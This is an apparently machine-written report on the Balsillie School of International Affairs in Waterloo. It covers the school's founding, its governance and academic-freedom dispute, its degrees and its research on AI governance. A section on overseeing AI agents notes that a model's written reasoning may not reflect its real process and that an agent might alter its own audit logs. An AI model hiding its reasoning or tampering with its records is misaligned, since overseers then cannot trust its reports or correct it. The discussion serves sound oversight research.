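# The Balsillie School of International Affairs and its research on global AI governance

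## How the school was founded and who runs it

The Balsillie School of International Affairs is a graduate school and research centre in Waterloo, Ontario. Three partners run it: the University of Waterloo, Wilfrid Laurier University (Laurier) and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank on the same campus. Its professors and students study global governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices by which states and other actors manage problems that cross borders. Much of their work concerns food, migration, security and the environment, and they took up AI later. According to the school's *Annual Report 2023-24*, the family foundation of Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, gave 5 million Canadian dollars in September 2023 for a programme on technology governance. In 2025 the school announced that Balsillie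 was giving it and Laurier another $5 million for work on digital governance. Readers interested in AI governance will most likely come across the school through its papers and courses on AI, or through Balsillie's own campaigning.

### The founding gift and the campus

CIGI is older than the school, and Balsillie founded it too. The historian John English, who ran CIGI until 2009, recalled in a letter that he and Balsillie had first wanted a centre of the United Nations University in Waterloo. They set up an independent think tank instead because the federal government, whose matching money they were seeking, hesitated. *Investigation into the Termination of Dr. Ramesh Thakur* (Findlay, 2010) reprints that letter and CIGI's account of its endowment, to which Balsillie gave $20 million and Mike Lazaridis, the other head of the BlackBerry company, gave $10 million. The Government of Canada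 matched their gifts with $30 million. CIGI is a charity that publishes research, holds conferences and makes policy recommendations. George Freeman (2012), who then led Waterloo's faculty association, told its members in *President's Message* that CIGI had about $200 million in assets and some 90 staff by 2011.

The partners announced the school on 25 June 2007. Balsillie was giving $50 million to the two universities and CIGI, and the University of Waterloo (2007) presented this as the start of a $100 million initiative, with 12 new research chairs and 24 new graduate fellowships. The gift would allow the universities to "generate" a further $25 million each over ten years, a total that included salaries, research revenue, government grants and student fees. Much of it was money that any growing graduate programme would receive and spend. Later accounts often say that each university invested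 $25 million of its own, which is a stronger claim than the announcement made. CIGI was to invest up to $17 million over the same ten years.

The universities received only part of the $50 million, since CIGI was also a recipient. According to Freeman, Waterloo and Laurier were each to get $12.6 million under the deed of gift of November 2007. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), the national body for faculty associations, gave a higher figure of $33 million, channelled through CIGI to the universities, in *Report finds Waterloo and Wilfrid Laurier universities unjustly dismissed Balsillie School director*.

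Freeman also calculated how much of the cost of the new positions the endowment would cover. At the 5 percent return the deed required, $12.6 million yields $630,000 a year. Six chairs at $150,000 each and twelve fellowships at $25,000 each cost $1.2 million a year, so the university had to find the remaining $570,000. The gift covered slightly more than half the cost and drew the universities' own money towards a field the donor had chosen. Freeman remarked that this money might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

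Governments paid for most of the building. The City of Waterloo leased the land beside CIGI for $1 a year, and in 2009 Canada and Ontario pledged $25 million each. CIGI said at the time that Balsillie would match the $50 million. The finished campus cost a reported $68 million, which leaves $18 million from all other sources, well short of a full match. The founders had hoped to move in by 2009, but classes began there in October 2011. The school fills about 60 percent of the complex, and the universities lease their space in it.

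### Who does what

The universities employ the professors and run the degree programmes. The school confers no degrees, according to the University of Waterloo's *Balsillie School receives $5 million for responsible technology*. CIGI's in-house experts and network of practitioners help guide the school's outreach and joint research. The school had a core staff of only six people in 2023-24, including the director.

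A six-member board, with two members from each partner, oversees the school. The annual report lists the members as of 31 August 2024, and the Balsillie School's *Board of Directors* page lists them as of January 2026.

| Partner | August 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | Jeff Casello (chair), Jatin Nathwani | Justin Wan (secretary), Veronica Kitchen |
| Wilfrid Laurier University | Brent Wolfe (secretary), Alistair Edgar | Heidi Northwood (chair), Alistair Edgar |
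| CIGI | Shelley Boettger (treasurer), Tracey Forrest | Shelley Boettger (treasurer), Tracey Forrest |

The chair passed from Waterloo to Laurier, while CIGI kept the treasurer's post and the same two representatives. They are Boettger, its chief financial officer, and Forrest, who directs its research on transformative technologies.

Under the governance document that the universities approved in 2012, a board decision needs the support of at least one member from each partner's pair, so any partner can block the other two. The director attends board meetings without a vote and reports to the board. A management team of two associate directors and a CIGI representative helps with daily business. A council discusses the school's affairs and can start an extraordinary review of a director who loses its confidence. It includes all the school's faculty members and representatives of staff, students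 and CIGI. The school still describes its management as consisting of the board, director, management team and council.

### Research clusters, faculty and fellows

Research at the school goes on in clusters, which are loose groups that share a theme and hold talks, workshops and reading groups. There were six in 2023-24:

- Conflict and Security
- Environment and Resources
- Global Institutions, Diplomacy and Justice
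- Global Political Economy
- Migration, Mobilities and Social Politics
- STEM for Global Resilience

Waterloo and Laurier professors lead the school's clusters, each of which has a doctoral student as support officer. Together, the clusters hosted just under half of the school's roughly 95 events that year. No cluster has AI as its sole subject. The closest is STEM for Global Resilience, led by Jatin Nathwani, a Waterloo professor of energy policy. Three of its twelve talks that year dealt with AI, one each on ethics, coping with uncertainty and energy poverty. The school also houses four research bodies that are known outside the school in their own right, all of which study migration or food.

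The annual report lists 58 faculty members and identifies each as belonging to Waterloo or Laurier. They range from holders of national research chairs to sessional lecturers. They join the school by choice, as Waterloo's president stressed in the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo Region Record article on Balsillie School governance*.

A "BSIA fellow" has a much looser tie to the school. The fellows' main jobs are elsewhere. Vijay Ganesh is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, Blayne Haggart teaches political science at Brock University, John Hancock works at the World Trade Organization and Hamid Arabzadeh runs a company. Others are Waterloo or Laurier professors in departments such as chemistry or public health. A fellow's paper on AI may therefore have no connection to the school beyond the author's listed affiliation. The school's website has no "affiliate" category, but outsiders use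 the word for both faculty and fellows. The "Balsillie Fellows" of the 2007 gift are instead graduate students with scholarships. CIGI also appoints its own fellows, some of whom, like the security scholar Wesley Wark, are fellows of the school as well.

### The dispute over academic freedom, 2010 to 2012

The school has had four directors. Ramesh Thakur served from 2008 to 2010, David Welch from 2010 to 2013 and John Ravenhill until 2019. Ann Fitz-Gerald, a professor in Laurier's political science department, succeeded him, won a second five-year term in 2023-24 and was still director in 2026. Thakur's departure set off a dispute, lasting more than two years, about how much say a donor's think tank should have in a university school.

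Thakur had been senior vice-rector of the United Nations University in Tokyo. In March 2009, at a meeting Balsillie chaired, the two university presidents moved and seconded a motion to extend his term to August 2013, which passed unanimously. Waterloo dismissed him fourteen months later.

The 2007 agreement left room for disputes over CIGI's role in the school. Under it, the director reported only to the university presidents, but CIGI held two of the six seats on the board that chose the director, and the agreement set few other boundaries. In October 2009, Thakur asked a CIGI manager not to attend a meeting on the curriculum of a planned law programme. According to Thakur, whose account of the conversation was the only one Findlay had, an angry Balsillie telephoned him to say that CIGI's board had put its own people in charge of such negotiations. Thakur said he replied that he took his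 orders from the presidents. That autumn, Cosimo Fiorenza, a tax lawyer on CIGI's operating board, wrote that CIGI needed to "be at the table regarding all of the academic discussions" because areas of study had to fit CIGI's themes and academic choices affected structure and finances.

English left CIGI in late November. Within days, Thakur heard rumours that he would be next, but in December Waterloo's president, David Johnston, assured him in writing that he wanted to reinforce Thakur's leadership. By mid-January the dean of arts, Ken Coates, was warning Thakur of "intelligence" about CIGI's plans, and the two men discussed terms on which Thakur might step down. Thakur then wrote to Laurier's president, copying Johnston and others, that he understood that CIGI wanted a new director and that Waterloo felt unable to resist, but none of them replied.

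On 6 February Waterloo's provost told CAUT that no partner had applied pressure over the directorship. The same day Thakur learned that the provost had ordered a review of his performance. In March Thakur circulated a memorandum that raised the case for a "quarantine" of the school's academic affairs from outside bodies. He refused a review under a policy written for heads of departments, and on 21 May the provost ended his directorship. CIGI cancelled his fellowship five days later.

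CAUT asked Findlay, a professor of English at the University of Saskatchewan, to investigate. He concluded that a purge was the most likely explanation, that the universities had given in to pressure from CIGI, and that they owed Thakur an apology and compensation. Fiorenza's own message shows that CIGI wanted to sit in on academic discussions. But the claim that CIGI forced the dismissal is an inference from the timing, the January emails and conversations with people who would not speak on the record. Findlay wrote only that the pressure was "possibly" a threat by CIGI to abandon its commitments.

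A rival explanation was that Thakur ran the school badly. Welch, who took over as interim director, and Thomas Homer-Dixon, another professor in a CIGI-funded chair, told Findlay that concern about Thakur's management was already growing when his term was extended. Coates said he was 75 percent responsible for the decision and comfortable with it, but in November 2009 he had written that the school had exceeded "the most optimistic forecasts". Will Coleman, who also held a CIGI chair, called the review premature and procedurally flawed. Frustration with Thakur was probably real, but it does not explain why the universities' view of him changed so fast.

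The three partners rejected the findings. In the University of Waterloo's *BSIA partners strenuously disagree with CAUT report* (2010), they denied that donor influence had played any part and said the director's role was mainly administrative, so his removal raised no question of academic freedom. Coates, Waterloo's dean, and MacLatchy, Laurier's provost, called the inquiry biased and incomplete in their letter *Balsillie report disappoints*. Findlay responded in *Len Findlay replies* that the universities had themselves withheld personnel information on privacy grounds and had said nothing about the fear he met among potential witnesses.

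The dispute then shifted from Thakur to the school's governance rules. In early 2012 the universities' senates approved a new governance document, and CAUT's academic freedom committee, now chaired by Findlay, recommended censure, a formal public condemnation of the two administrations. The committee also wanted to censure York University over a deal with CIGI for ten chairs in international law, and CAUT reported that Findlay thought York's case the most serious. York abandoned the deal. On 27 April CAUT's council gave Waterloo and Laurier until November to amend their document. CAUT (2012) objected that CIGI would have a veto over the choice of director, the budget, the strategic direction of research and which degree programmes carried the school's name. The universities also had to consult CIGI about candidates for the chairs that the gift funded.

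Laurier and Waterloo replied the same day that the allegations had "no basis in fact" and that the document kept academic matters entirely within the universities (Wilfrid Laurier University, *Laurier and Waterloo respond to CAUT motion*, 2012). Waterloo's president also said in the local newspaper that Balsillie had never tried to interfere with academic freedom.

Freeman's defence carries more weight because his association had tried to prevent Thakur's dismissal and thought the 2007 agreement badly flawed. He argued that CAUT had treated the school like a university department, which hires professors and controls courses, and where such a veto would be disastrous. He saw the school as closer to a research centre, and said its label on a degree programme mainly determined which students could get its scholarships and other extras. In his view, the veto protected each partner from bullying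 by the other two. His association had also won an amendment in Waterloo's senate to make clear that the board could not block a research topic that arose from the normal development of the curriculum. He believed his association cast the only vote against CAUT's motion.

The two sides settled in November 2012, and the universities and CIGI signed a memorandum stating that CIGI, the school, its board and its director have no authority over "any academic matter whatsoever" in the academic programmes. It limits the board to management, operations and the non-academic budget, and denies the director a decisive role in appointing faculty or selecting students. CAUT's council then voted unanimously to drop the censure, according to CAUT's *McGill, Wilfrid Laurier, Waterloo actions end threat of censure*. CIGI also claimed success. Its vice-president for public affairs, Fred Kuntz, said in *Local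 universities free from censure*, a report in Laurier's student newspaper, The Cord, that the governance agreement had been "recognized as valid". CIGI kept its seats on the board, and the board kept the power to choose the director, but CIGI gave up any claim to the place in academic discussions that Fiorenza had asked for in 2009.

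## Degrees and training in technology governance

The 2012 settlement left academic programmes to the universities, so Waterloo and Laurier run the degrees, which require almost no study of AI. The school itself runs short courses, internships and a competition on technology. Most of these started in 2023 or later, with funding from Jim Balsillie.

### The four degrees

| Degree | University | Length and structure |
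|---|---|---|
| MA in Global Governance | Waterloo | 16 months: six courses, a research paper and an internship |
| Master of International Public Policy | Laurier | One year: twelve courses over three terms |
| PhD in Global Governance | Waterloo or Laurier, through a joint programme | Four required courses, further courses in the student's fields, and a dissertation |
| Master of Development Practice | Waterloo | 12 months: eight courses and a placement |

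MA students spend two terms taking courses, one term writing a research paper of 40 to 60 pages and one term as interns, according to the Balsillie School's *Graduate Handbook* (2026). Their six courses must include the core course on global governance and one each in history, economics and political science, which leaves two electives. They must also attend six of the school's events each term.

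Wilfrid Laurier University's master's degree (MIPP) has six compulsory courses, according to the Balsillie School's *MIPP Course Requirements*. Four cover public sector economics, policy analysis, comparative public policy and globalization, and two are seminars built around policy projects. Students also take three courses in a field of their choice. Laurier considers up to ten new students for the doctoral programme each year.

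The development degree came to the Balsillie School in September 2025 with 14 students. Waterloo's School of Environment, Enterprise and Development still administers it, according to the Balsillie School's *The BSIA welcomes a new Masters program in September*. Students take their core courses and have desks in the Balsillie School's building, and they can join that school's technology activities.

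### How much of the teaching concerns AI

The Balsillie School's *MAGG Courses* lists 15 courses for MA students in 2026-27, none of which has AI, data or technology as its subject. The closest is an elective on urban security, whose description mentions the role of "big data" in surveillance. A course on governing the global economy uses intellectual property rights as one of its cases. The doctoral list, *PhD Courses*, is similar. Its four required courses cover global governance, economics, history and research methods, and the methods course includes statistics but nothing on AI.

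Course descriptions are a rough guide to how much students can learn about AI. A professor can spend a week on AI in a course with a general title, and MA students can write their research papers on it. With the programme director's approval, they can also take relevant courses from other graduate programmes at the two universities. But students who do not seek out AI can finish either degree without taking a course on it.

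The development degree probably adds little to training in technology governance. Its courses that count towards the MA's optional peace specialization cover food systems, economics, water and sustainability, according to the Balsillie School's *MA in Global Governance*.

Laurier's master's degree offers the most training in technology governance. One compulsory course teaches students to acquire and analyse data with common statistical software, but this prepares them to evaluate policies in general. In May 2025, Wilfrid Laurier University's *International Public Policy (MIPP)* listed four concentrations: environmental policy, economic relations, human security and global migration. The university has since added a fifth, Digital Policy Innovation, which is more relevant to technology governance. If it follows the pattern of the others, students who choose it will take three of their twelve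 courses in the field, and other students can skip it. The Balsillie School's own page on the degree still lists only the original four concentrations and gives no courses for the fifth.

Balsillie's second gift may have led to the new concentration. In *Laurier and Balsillie School celebrate Jim Balsillie's $5-million gift* (2025), Wilfrid Laurier University promised new courses for this degree and a proposed graduate degree in law and digital governance. The timing is consistent with this, but Laurier's description of the concentration does not mention the gift.

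All MA students must follow rules on their own use of generative AI. Instructors set the limits for each course. For the research paper, the student and supervisor negotiate and sign a contract on which uses of AI are acceptable in research and in writing, and neither can change it alone. The supervisory committee can fail a paper that breaks the contract, and the student then loses good standing and therefore eligibility for funding. If the university's rules differ from the programme's, the stricter rule applies.

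### The Technology Governance Initiative

The school's main work on technology is outside these degrees, in its Technology Governance Initiative. Technology governance means the laws, standards, institutions and norms that guide how people develop and use a technology. A 2023 gift from the Balsillie family foundation established the initiative, and the school then formed a steering committee to advise on all of its activities. The initiative includes visiting scholars, teaching cases, a survey of technology leaders and several activities for students.

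Waterloo's president, Vivek Goel, used health data to explain why the university welcomed the gift. Sharing health data between laboratories and jurisdictions could improve care, but the data is deeply personal. Goel said the initiative's thinking on governance would be vital to keeping public trust if AI is to process large amounts of this data.

The school piloted its summer course in 2023, before the foundation's donation that September, and later made the course part of the initiative.

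### The summer school

The Technology Governance Summer School is a two-week program of lectures, case studies and group exercises for graduate students in policy, social science, science and engineering. In August 2024 it had 35 students from Canada and abroad, according to the Balsillie School's annual report. Jatin Nathwani, who directed it with Ann Fitz-Gerald, called it a "boot camp" in *BSIA's Technology Governance Summer School Wins APSIA Innovation Award*.

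The Balsillie School's *Technology Governance Summer School Agenda* (2025) lists 32 teaching sessions over eight days. Eight of them, totalling about eleven hours, were on AI. Four of these introduced the technology: how large language models work, the history of AI, how AI systems work more generally, and a group exercise with AI tools. The other four covered law and ethics in health care, public participation in governing AI, the use of AI to gather public opinion, and the future of work. No session title mentions the safety of advanced AI systems or international rules for them, though speakers may have raised either.

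The remaining sessions covered cybersecurity, computer chips, energy, migration, water, defence and space. Three were on intangible assets, which are valuable things without physical form, such as data, patents and software.

These assets had a larger place in the August 2026 programme. The Balsillie School's *2026 Technology Governance Summer School* has eight themes, one of which covers both AI and semiconductors. The others include the valuation of data, intellectual property and technical standards, trade in digital services, and "sovereign compute", meaning computing capacity under a country's own control. The programme is closer to a course on the digital economy that includes AI.

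The course is optional and leads to a certificate. On its pages for both of its older master's degrees, the school describes the course as free for students in affiliated programmes, but in 2026 it charged its own students $250. Others paid $499, or $399 if they registered early.

In 2025 the Association of Professional Schools of International Affairs (APSIA) gave the 2024 summer school its innovation award for professional development programmes. Representatives of member schools scored the nominees against standard criteria, and the summer school beat six others, including entries from Johns Hopkins and Rice. The award shows that people who run similar programmes thought well of the course, but it is weaker evidence about what students did with the training.

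The University of Toronto's Munk School won a different category that year with a course specifically on AI. The school had developed the course with the federal government's training school, and both students and federal employees took it.

The Balsillie School's *Technology Governance Summer School* includes four favourable comments from people who attended, three of them participants and one a guest expert. One participant valued learning how many issues in technology need political attention, and another praised the instructors. None of the comments describes a job or a policy that came out of the course.

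### Masterclasses and internships

In February and March 2024, the school also held four three-hour masterclasses for its own students. They gave an overview of technology governance and introductions to generative AI, computer security and data science. Mark Humphries, a Laurier professor, taught the session on AI. The Balsillie School counted 80 students across the four sessions, though some may have been counted more than once. All four instructors taught again at the 2025 summer school, which covered similar subjects.

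The initiative paid for seven internships in 2023-24. The hosts included Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organization; the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group for technology companies; and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. The annual report does not list the interns' projects or later jobs, so it is unclear how many worked on AI or whether the placements helped them find work.

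According to the Balsillie School's *Master of International Public Policy*, 82 percent of graduates of Laurier's master's program found full-time positions within a year. The figure dates from 2021, two years before the gift, and covers jobs of every kind. It provides a baseline for the degree, but measuring the effect of the technology training would require later figures that separate students who had it from those who did not.

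### The Policy Challenge

The Balsillie School runs the Technology Governance Policy Challenge with American University in Washington. It is an annual competition for teams of graduate students from schools of international affairs. Each team writes a policy brief on a problem within the year's theme and presents its proposal to judges from universities, government, industry or charities.

The third challenge, in February 2026, was on green technologies for dealing with climate change. Teams came from nine schools in seven countries, including Sciences Po in France, Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and the University of the Western Cape in South Africa. The judges were a scholar from the University of Nebraska and two specialists, one from the Cascade Institute and one from a clean energy centre in British Columbia. According to the Balsillie School's *BSIA hosts third annual Technology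 Governance Policy Challenge*, a team from Canada's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs won the prize for best brief with a proposal on methane emissions from Canadian farming. The University of Warwick won best presentation for one on floating solar panels.

Neither winning entry was about AI, and earlier themes were just as broad. The Balsillie School's *Technology Governance Policy Challenge* gives the full run:

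| Year | Theme |
|---|---|
| 2024 (pilot) | Technology and foreign interference in elections |
| 2025 | Emerging technology and migration |
| 2026 | Green technologies and climate change |
| 2027 (planned for February) | Dual-use technologies and humanitarian and development aid |

AI can come up under any of these headings. Entries in the school's 2025 Technology Governance Policy Challenge covered nine topics, two of them explicitly about AI: regulatory standards for its use in migration, and policy design based on ethics. Others dealt with digital identity documents, the recognition of refugees' qualifications and maps that predict smuggling. Both prizes went to teams working on remittances, the money that migrants send home, according to the Balsillie School's *BSIA hosts second annual Technology Governance Policy Challenge*. The school, then, uses "technology governance" to mean the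 governance of almost any technology, so counting its activities under that name overstates its work on AI.

The competition has grown. American University was the only partner in the pilot, the 2026 event was twice the size of the previous one, and the school lists twelve participating institutions for 2027. The school has also published the 2025 and 2026 briefs as anthologies, which made the students' ideas available to officials, and it planned to release the first before an international review of the global agreement on migration. Its accounts of the competition do not mention any government or agency adopting one of the ideas.

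Since 2015 the school has run a Graduate Fellowship with Global Affairs Canada, which gives selected master's students a more direct route to officials as they develop policy research under senior scholars. Students in the two older master's programmes also write briefs for an annual report on global trends. The 2025 edition, which the school announced in *BSIA releases "The Illiberal Order"*, covered technology-driven warfare, digital authoritarianism and satellite data among many other topics.

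### Courses for officials and professionals

The Balsillie Executive Institute, which the school launched in April 2021, sells short courses to people who already have jobs. According to the school's *Executive Courses*, full courses last four days to two weeks and masterclasses three hours. The institute also designs courses for particular organizations.

The institute's most recent published enrolment figures are for 2023-24, when it taught 200 participants over 141 hours in seven executive courses and its first masterclasses. The total probably includes the school's own students in the four technology masterclasses. Government was an important customer. Twenty people from Global Affairs Canada took a course in French on using evidence in decisions, and officials from several agencies attended masterclasses on national security. The technology series that year was for students, while the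 series for officials covered security legislation, foreign interference, economic security and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

Technology courses for professionals came later. In May 2025 the institute was due to begin a five-week online certificate on governance and innovation in an economy of data, intellectual property and digital platforms. The Balsillie School's *Registration Open for BEI's Executive Certificate in Governance and Innovation* advertised it to people in government, business and charities. In June, Laurier and the school promised executive programmes on AI, cybersecurity, data governance and digital trade as part of Balsillie's second gift.

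By January 2026 the institute had released eight self-paced online modules in "Digital Policy Innovation", which is also the name of Laurier's new concentration. Professionals can take the modules individually or complete five for a certificate. APSIA's *Balsillie Executive Institute Launches OnDemand Modules in Digital Policy Innovation* (2026) lists digital governance, leadership, innovation policy and institutional change among the modules' subjects, but does not mention AI. The 2023-24 enrolment figures predate both the certificate and the modules, so they do not include officials who have taken either one.

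## What the school's researchers have argued about AI and digital governance

The school began researching AI before Jim Balsillie funded such work. On 14 January 2021 it held a four-hour workshop with CIGI and the Global Arena Research Institute. About 20 scholars, officials and industry figures took part, including people from the UK Cabinet Office, the European Defence Agency and Volkswagen. The organizers wanted to develop a research programme that combined computer science and public policy.

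The Balsillie School's *AI, Global Governance and International Public Policy* describes a workshop on who should answer for automated decisions and whether the world needs a common forum on AI. One suggestion was that governments consult the public before introducing an AI system, much as they would before passing a law. A recent example of what could go wrong came from the UK, where the education ministry assigned grades by a statistical procedure after the pandemic forced it to cancel school exams, and students protested. The workshop took place almost two years before the release of ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest.

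Most of the later work is in the Balsillie Papers, short, peer-reviewed policy articles that the school has published since spring 2020. The Technology Governance Initiative's visiting researchers, known as Balsillie Scholars, usually stay for a few months. The initiative's teaching cases, the Balsillie Case Studies, are peer-reviewed and include one on AI in immigration. The school planned the initiative's Balsillie Survey for autumn 2025, but it is unclear whether any results have come out.

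The Balsillie School's *Balsillie Scholars* lists 19 past and current scholars, and six of their descriptions mention AI. Others work on subjects such as green hydrogen, undersea cables and nuclear waste.

Several of the school's researchers start from the idea that whoever controls data has power over others. Two of the school's fellows, Blayne Haggart and York University's Natasha Tusikov, wrote a book about this idea, *The New Knowledge*, and the school hosted a launch in November 2023. The same idea appears in the school's work on national security.

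### Disinformation and national security

*Artificial Intelligence and New Threat Vectors* (2023) explores how malicious uses of AI might combine. Fitz-Gerald, the school's director, and Vijay Ganesh, one of its fellows, wrote it with Halyna Padalko and Dmytro Chumachenko, a Ukrainian computer scientist who later became a Balsillie Scholar.

The paper begins with the technical literature on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people, and on programs that generate text. Researchers had built detectors that looked for a natural heart rate or blinking pattern, but the forgeries were improving too. The paper then sorts the threats its authors found into three groups.

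| Fake identities | Fake information | Fake behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Invented opinion leaders | Untraceable disinformation | Manipulated online discussion |
| Deepfakes of real people | Biased or discriminatory content | Profiling and targeting |
| Impersonation and identity theft | Text that passes as human writing | Social engineering, such as phishing |

Next they applied Field Anomaly Relaxation, a method for building scenarios. An analyst lists the factors that matter, writes the possible states of each in a column, and links one entry from each column to form a scenario. Three columns of three entries allow 27 combinations, of which the authors sketched four:

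1. A deepfake discredits a leader, untraceable disinformation backs it up, and the attackers then target the leader's institutions. The authors' example is the fake video of President Zelenskyy urging Ukrainians to surrender, which hackers spread in 2022.
2. An invented opinion leader spreads biased content to deepen political divisions. Here the example is a network of accounts whose owners posed as African American supporters of Donald Trump.
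3. An invented opinion leader, with fake followers, uses humanlike text to shift public opinion.
4. A fraudster impersonates someone, writes convincing messages and tricks the victim into giving up information. The authors cite the Capital One breach, in which thieves obtained the social insurance numbers of over a million Canadians.

Fitz-Gerald and colleagues drew three trends from these scenarios. Governments would be less able to anticipate threats, because few people understand both policy and technology and online abuse would deter capable people from public office. Social conflict would spread as trust in institutions fell. Countries without the necessary skills would come to depend on foreign suppliers and lose intellectual property. They recommended that governments treat data as an instrument of national power, consider new institutions for it, and reform education at every level.

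The scenarios help show how separate tricks reinforce each other, but they only weakly support the trends. The authors assigned no probabilities and did not explain why they chose these four combinations over the other 23. The fake accounts date from 2020 and the Capital One theft from 2019, and the authors did not show that AI played a part in either. They also attributed the 2023 violence in Paris and Sweden and higher crime in Toronto to the second trend, without tracing any of it to AI. They called the analysis preliminary and asked for more research of the same kind.

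The school's main outside partnership on AI also focuses on security. In July 2025 the school and CIGI announced two years of joint work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. RUSI's director general, Rachel Ellehuus, said that countries such as Britain and Canada were potentially vulnerable as the US and China moved ahead in advanced technology. The partners planned research, commentaries, policy briefs and webinars through 2025 and 2026, according to the school's *BSIA announces new partnership to explore the impact of disruptive technologies*.

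### Oversight of AI agents

By 2026 some of the school's authors had moved from writing about people who misuse AI to writing about AI systems that act on their own, known as agents. Abbas Yazdinejad, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, was a Balsillie Scholar from January to August that year and wrote two papers on agents, the first with Hadis Karimipour and the Waterloo professor Jatin Nathwani. Network defenders increasingly use software that can detect and block an attack before anyone has read the alert, but existing rules assume that a person makes the decision.

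In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) used energy systems and smart grids as their example. They proposed that human judgment set limits on an agent's autonomy, that explicit thresholds determine when a person must step in, that auditors be able to check what the agent did, and that countries coordinate.

The second paper turned the idea of auditing into a detailed checklist. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Fitz-Gerald (2026), in *FAIR-A4*, described an agent's behaviour with two equations:

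$$a_t = \pi(m_t, o_t, T, P)$$

$$m_{t+1} = u(m_t, o_t, a_t)$$

An agent chooses each action based on its memory, what it observes, the tools it can use and the policy that governs it. It then updates its memory, which affects what it does next. A mistaken memory can therefore lead to a bad decision long after the agent stored it. The usual safety documents describe the training data and the model as it was at release, so they cannot explain such a decision.

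The name comes from the FAIR principles for scientific data, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The paper applies these four principles to agents and adds four more.

| Property | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|
| Findable | A register of the agent's tools, memories and capabilities |
| Accessible | Rules on which tools it may use, and when |
| Interoperable | Standard formats for memories and tool calls |
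| Reusable | Logs from which investigators can replay a decision |
| Auditable | A record of the memories, tool outputs and reasoning behind each action |
| Accountable | A responsible person or organization for each component |
| Actionable | Ways to intervene during operation, such as kill switches and rate limits |
| Attributable | A trail from each action back to its data sources and governing policy |

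Their worked example is an imagined security centre for a regional power network. An agent sees unusual traffic, looks up past incidents, consults several security tools, then isolates a computer and blocks a range of addresses, all within seconds. Under the checklist, the centre's managers would already have set how confident the agent had to be before it isolated or blocked anything, and investigators could later see why it chose that computer.

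The authors distinguished between reusable, auditable and attributable logs. A reusable log lets investigators reproduce a decision, an auditable log shows why it was made, and an attributable log identifies who and what was responsible. Many agents choose partly at random, so a replay may give a different result. The authors therefore proposed recording the random seed and the probabilities from which the agent drew its action.

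A larger difficulty is that the checklist depends on accurate logs and working controls. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its action, and an agent with broad permissions might be able to change its own records. The authors discussed neither problem and did not test the checklist on a real system. The checklist is more useful to a government buying an agent, which could ask the supplier whether the product can be restricted, audited and stopped.

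### Public money and private companies

Ana Brandusescu, a Balsillie Scholar from October 2024 to April 2025, also focused on government purchasing, but asked whether governments should deal with some suppliers at all. In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, Brandusescu (2025) argued that large technology companies have gained so much influence over regulation that the governance of AI is turning into governance by AI, in which companies and agencies use AI to make decisions about people with little public control. The harms in the paper include poor pay and traumatic work for people who screen content for AI companies, data centres' water use, and job losses.

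The main example is Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The federal government announced a $240 million investment in the company in December 2024. That month Cohere also began a partnership with Palantir, an American data company that human rights groups have criticized for its work with US immigration enforcement. The partnership gave Palantir's customers access to Cohere's models through Palantir's software. The government had set no conditions on the partnerships that publicly funded companies could enter. In Brandusescu's view, it had also done too little to keep these companies under Canadian ownership. The American company ServiceNow bought Element AI, an earlier recipient of public money, for $230 million.

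Brandusescu recommended conditions on public investment, a public register of free software trials in government, a list of companies linked to human rights abuses, and the removal of Palantir from the federal list of approved AI suppliers. The recommendations would also require every company operating in Canada to assess the impact of its algorithms, as a government directive now requires federal departments to do.

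The Cohere case supports the point about conditions, since the government had little say once it had invested. It is weaker as evidence of harm, because Brandusescu did not show that anyone used Cohere's models in the abuses attributed to Palantir. The recommendations also don't address the possibility that tighter conditions could make it harder for Canadian companies to find customers and investors.

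Matt Malone, a Balsillie Scholar in late 2024 and again from March to August 2026, studies what citizens can find out about government, including its use of AI. In a 2025 article, according to the series' summary (Balsillie Papers, 2025), Malone warned that Bill C-8, a proposed law on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, could disrupt the arrangement under which companies in Canada handle Europeans' personal data.

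### Canada among larger powers

James W. Hinton and Fabrice Blais-Savoie compared Canada's AI strategy with South Korea's in a case study that the Balsillie School publicized in October 2025. They contrasted an open approach to intellectual property with one focused on patents, and examined how the choice affected innovation. Their related article in the Balsillie Papers, *Canada's Deteriorating AI Position*, surveys AI patents around the world, examines what happened to Canada's apparent early lead, and tracks how patents moved between owners in different countries.

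Patents matter because their owners can charge others for an invention or stop them from using it. They are a less reliable measure of a country's strength in AI, since researchers publish many important methods openly. Canada unveiled an AI strategy in June 2026, according to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*. The case study predates that strategy, so its account of Canadian policy may be out of date.

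In a 2025 Balsillie Paper, Fred Cheung similarly concluded from the US restrictions on chip exports that Canada, which imports most of its computer chips, should build up its own chip industry.

Five master's students took a more diplomatic approach in a brief they wrote early in the Biden administration, four of them from Waterloo's programme and one from Laurier's. Farid, Mungai and colleagues, in *Unlikely Allies*, argued that Canada could not help build global rules for AI by working only with the US and Europe. They made four recommendations:

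- Canada should engage China on AI governance, together with its allies, because it lacks the capacity to do so alone.
- It should set up AI centres with African universities and link them to those in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal.
- It should convene a task force of governments, companies, charities and academics to set standards based on human rights.
- It should support a Digital Sovereignty Board through which African countries could gain more control over their data.

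The students admitted that political tensions left little room for talks with China, but they argued that rules without China would be worse for Canada in the long run and that universities could start the conversation on more neutral ground. They cited the University of Waterloo's research with Chinese institutions on self-driving vehicles as a model. But the brief also warned about China's exports of surveillance technology and about weapons that use AI, and research on machine vision and navigation can contribute to both. The African proposals are also in tension, because the students wanted large technology companies to help pay for the university programme, while the proposed board was supposed to reduce Africa's dependence on outsiders.

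In a more recent Balsillie Papers article, Mulugeta Dinbabo, Oluwaseyi Agboola and Bezawork Kassa argued that AI could widen income gaps by displacing low- and middle-skilled workers from routine office tasks, and that AI rules for Africa should reflect regional needs.

### Energy, water and minerals

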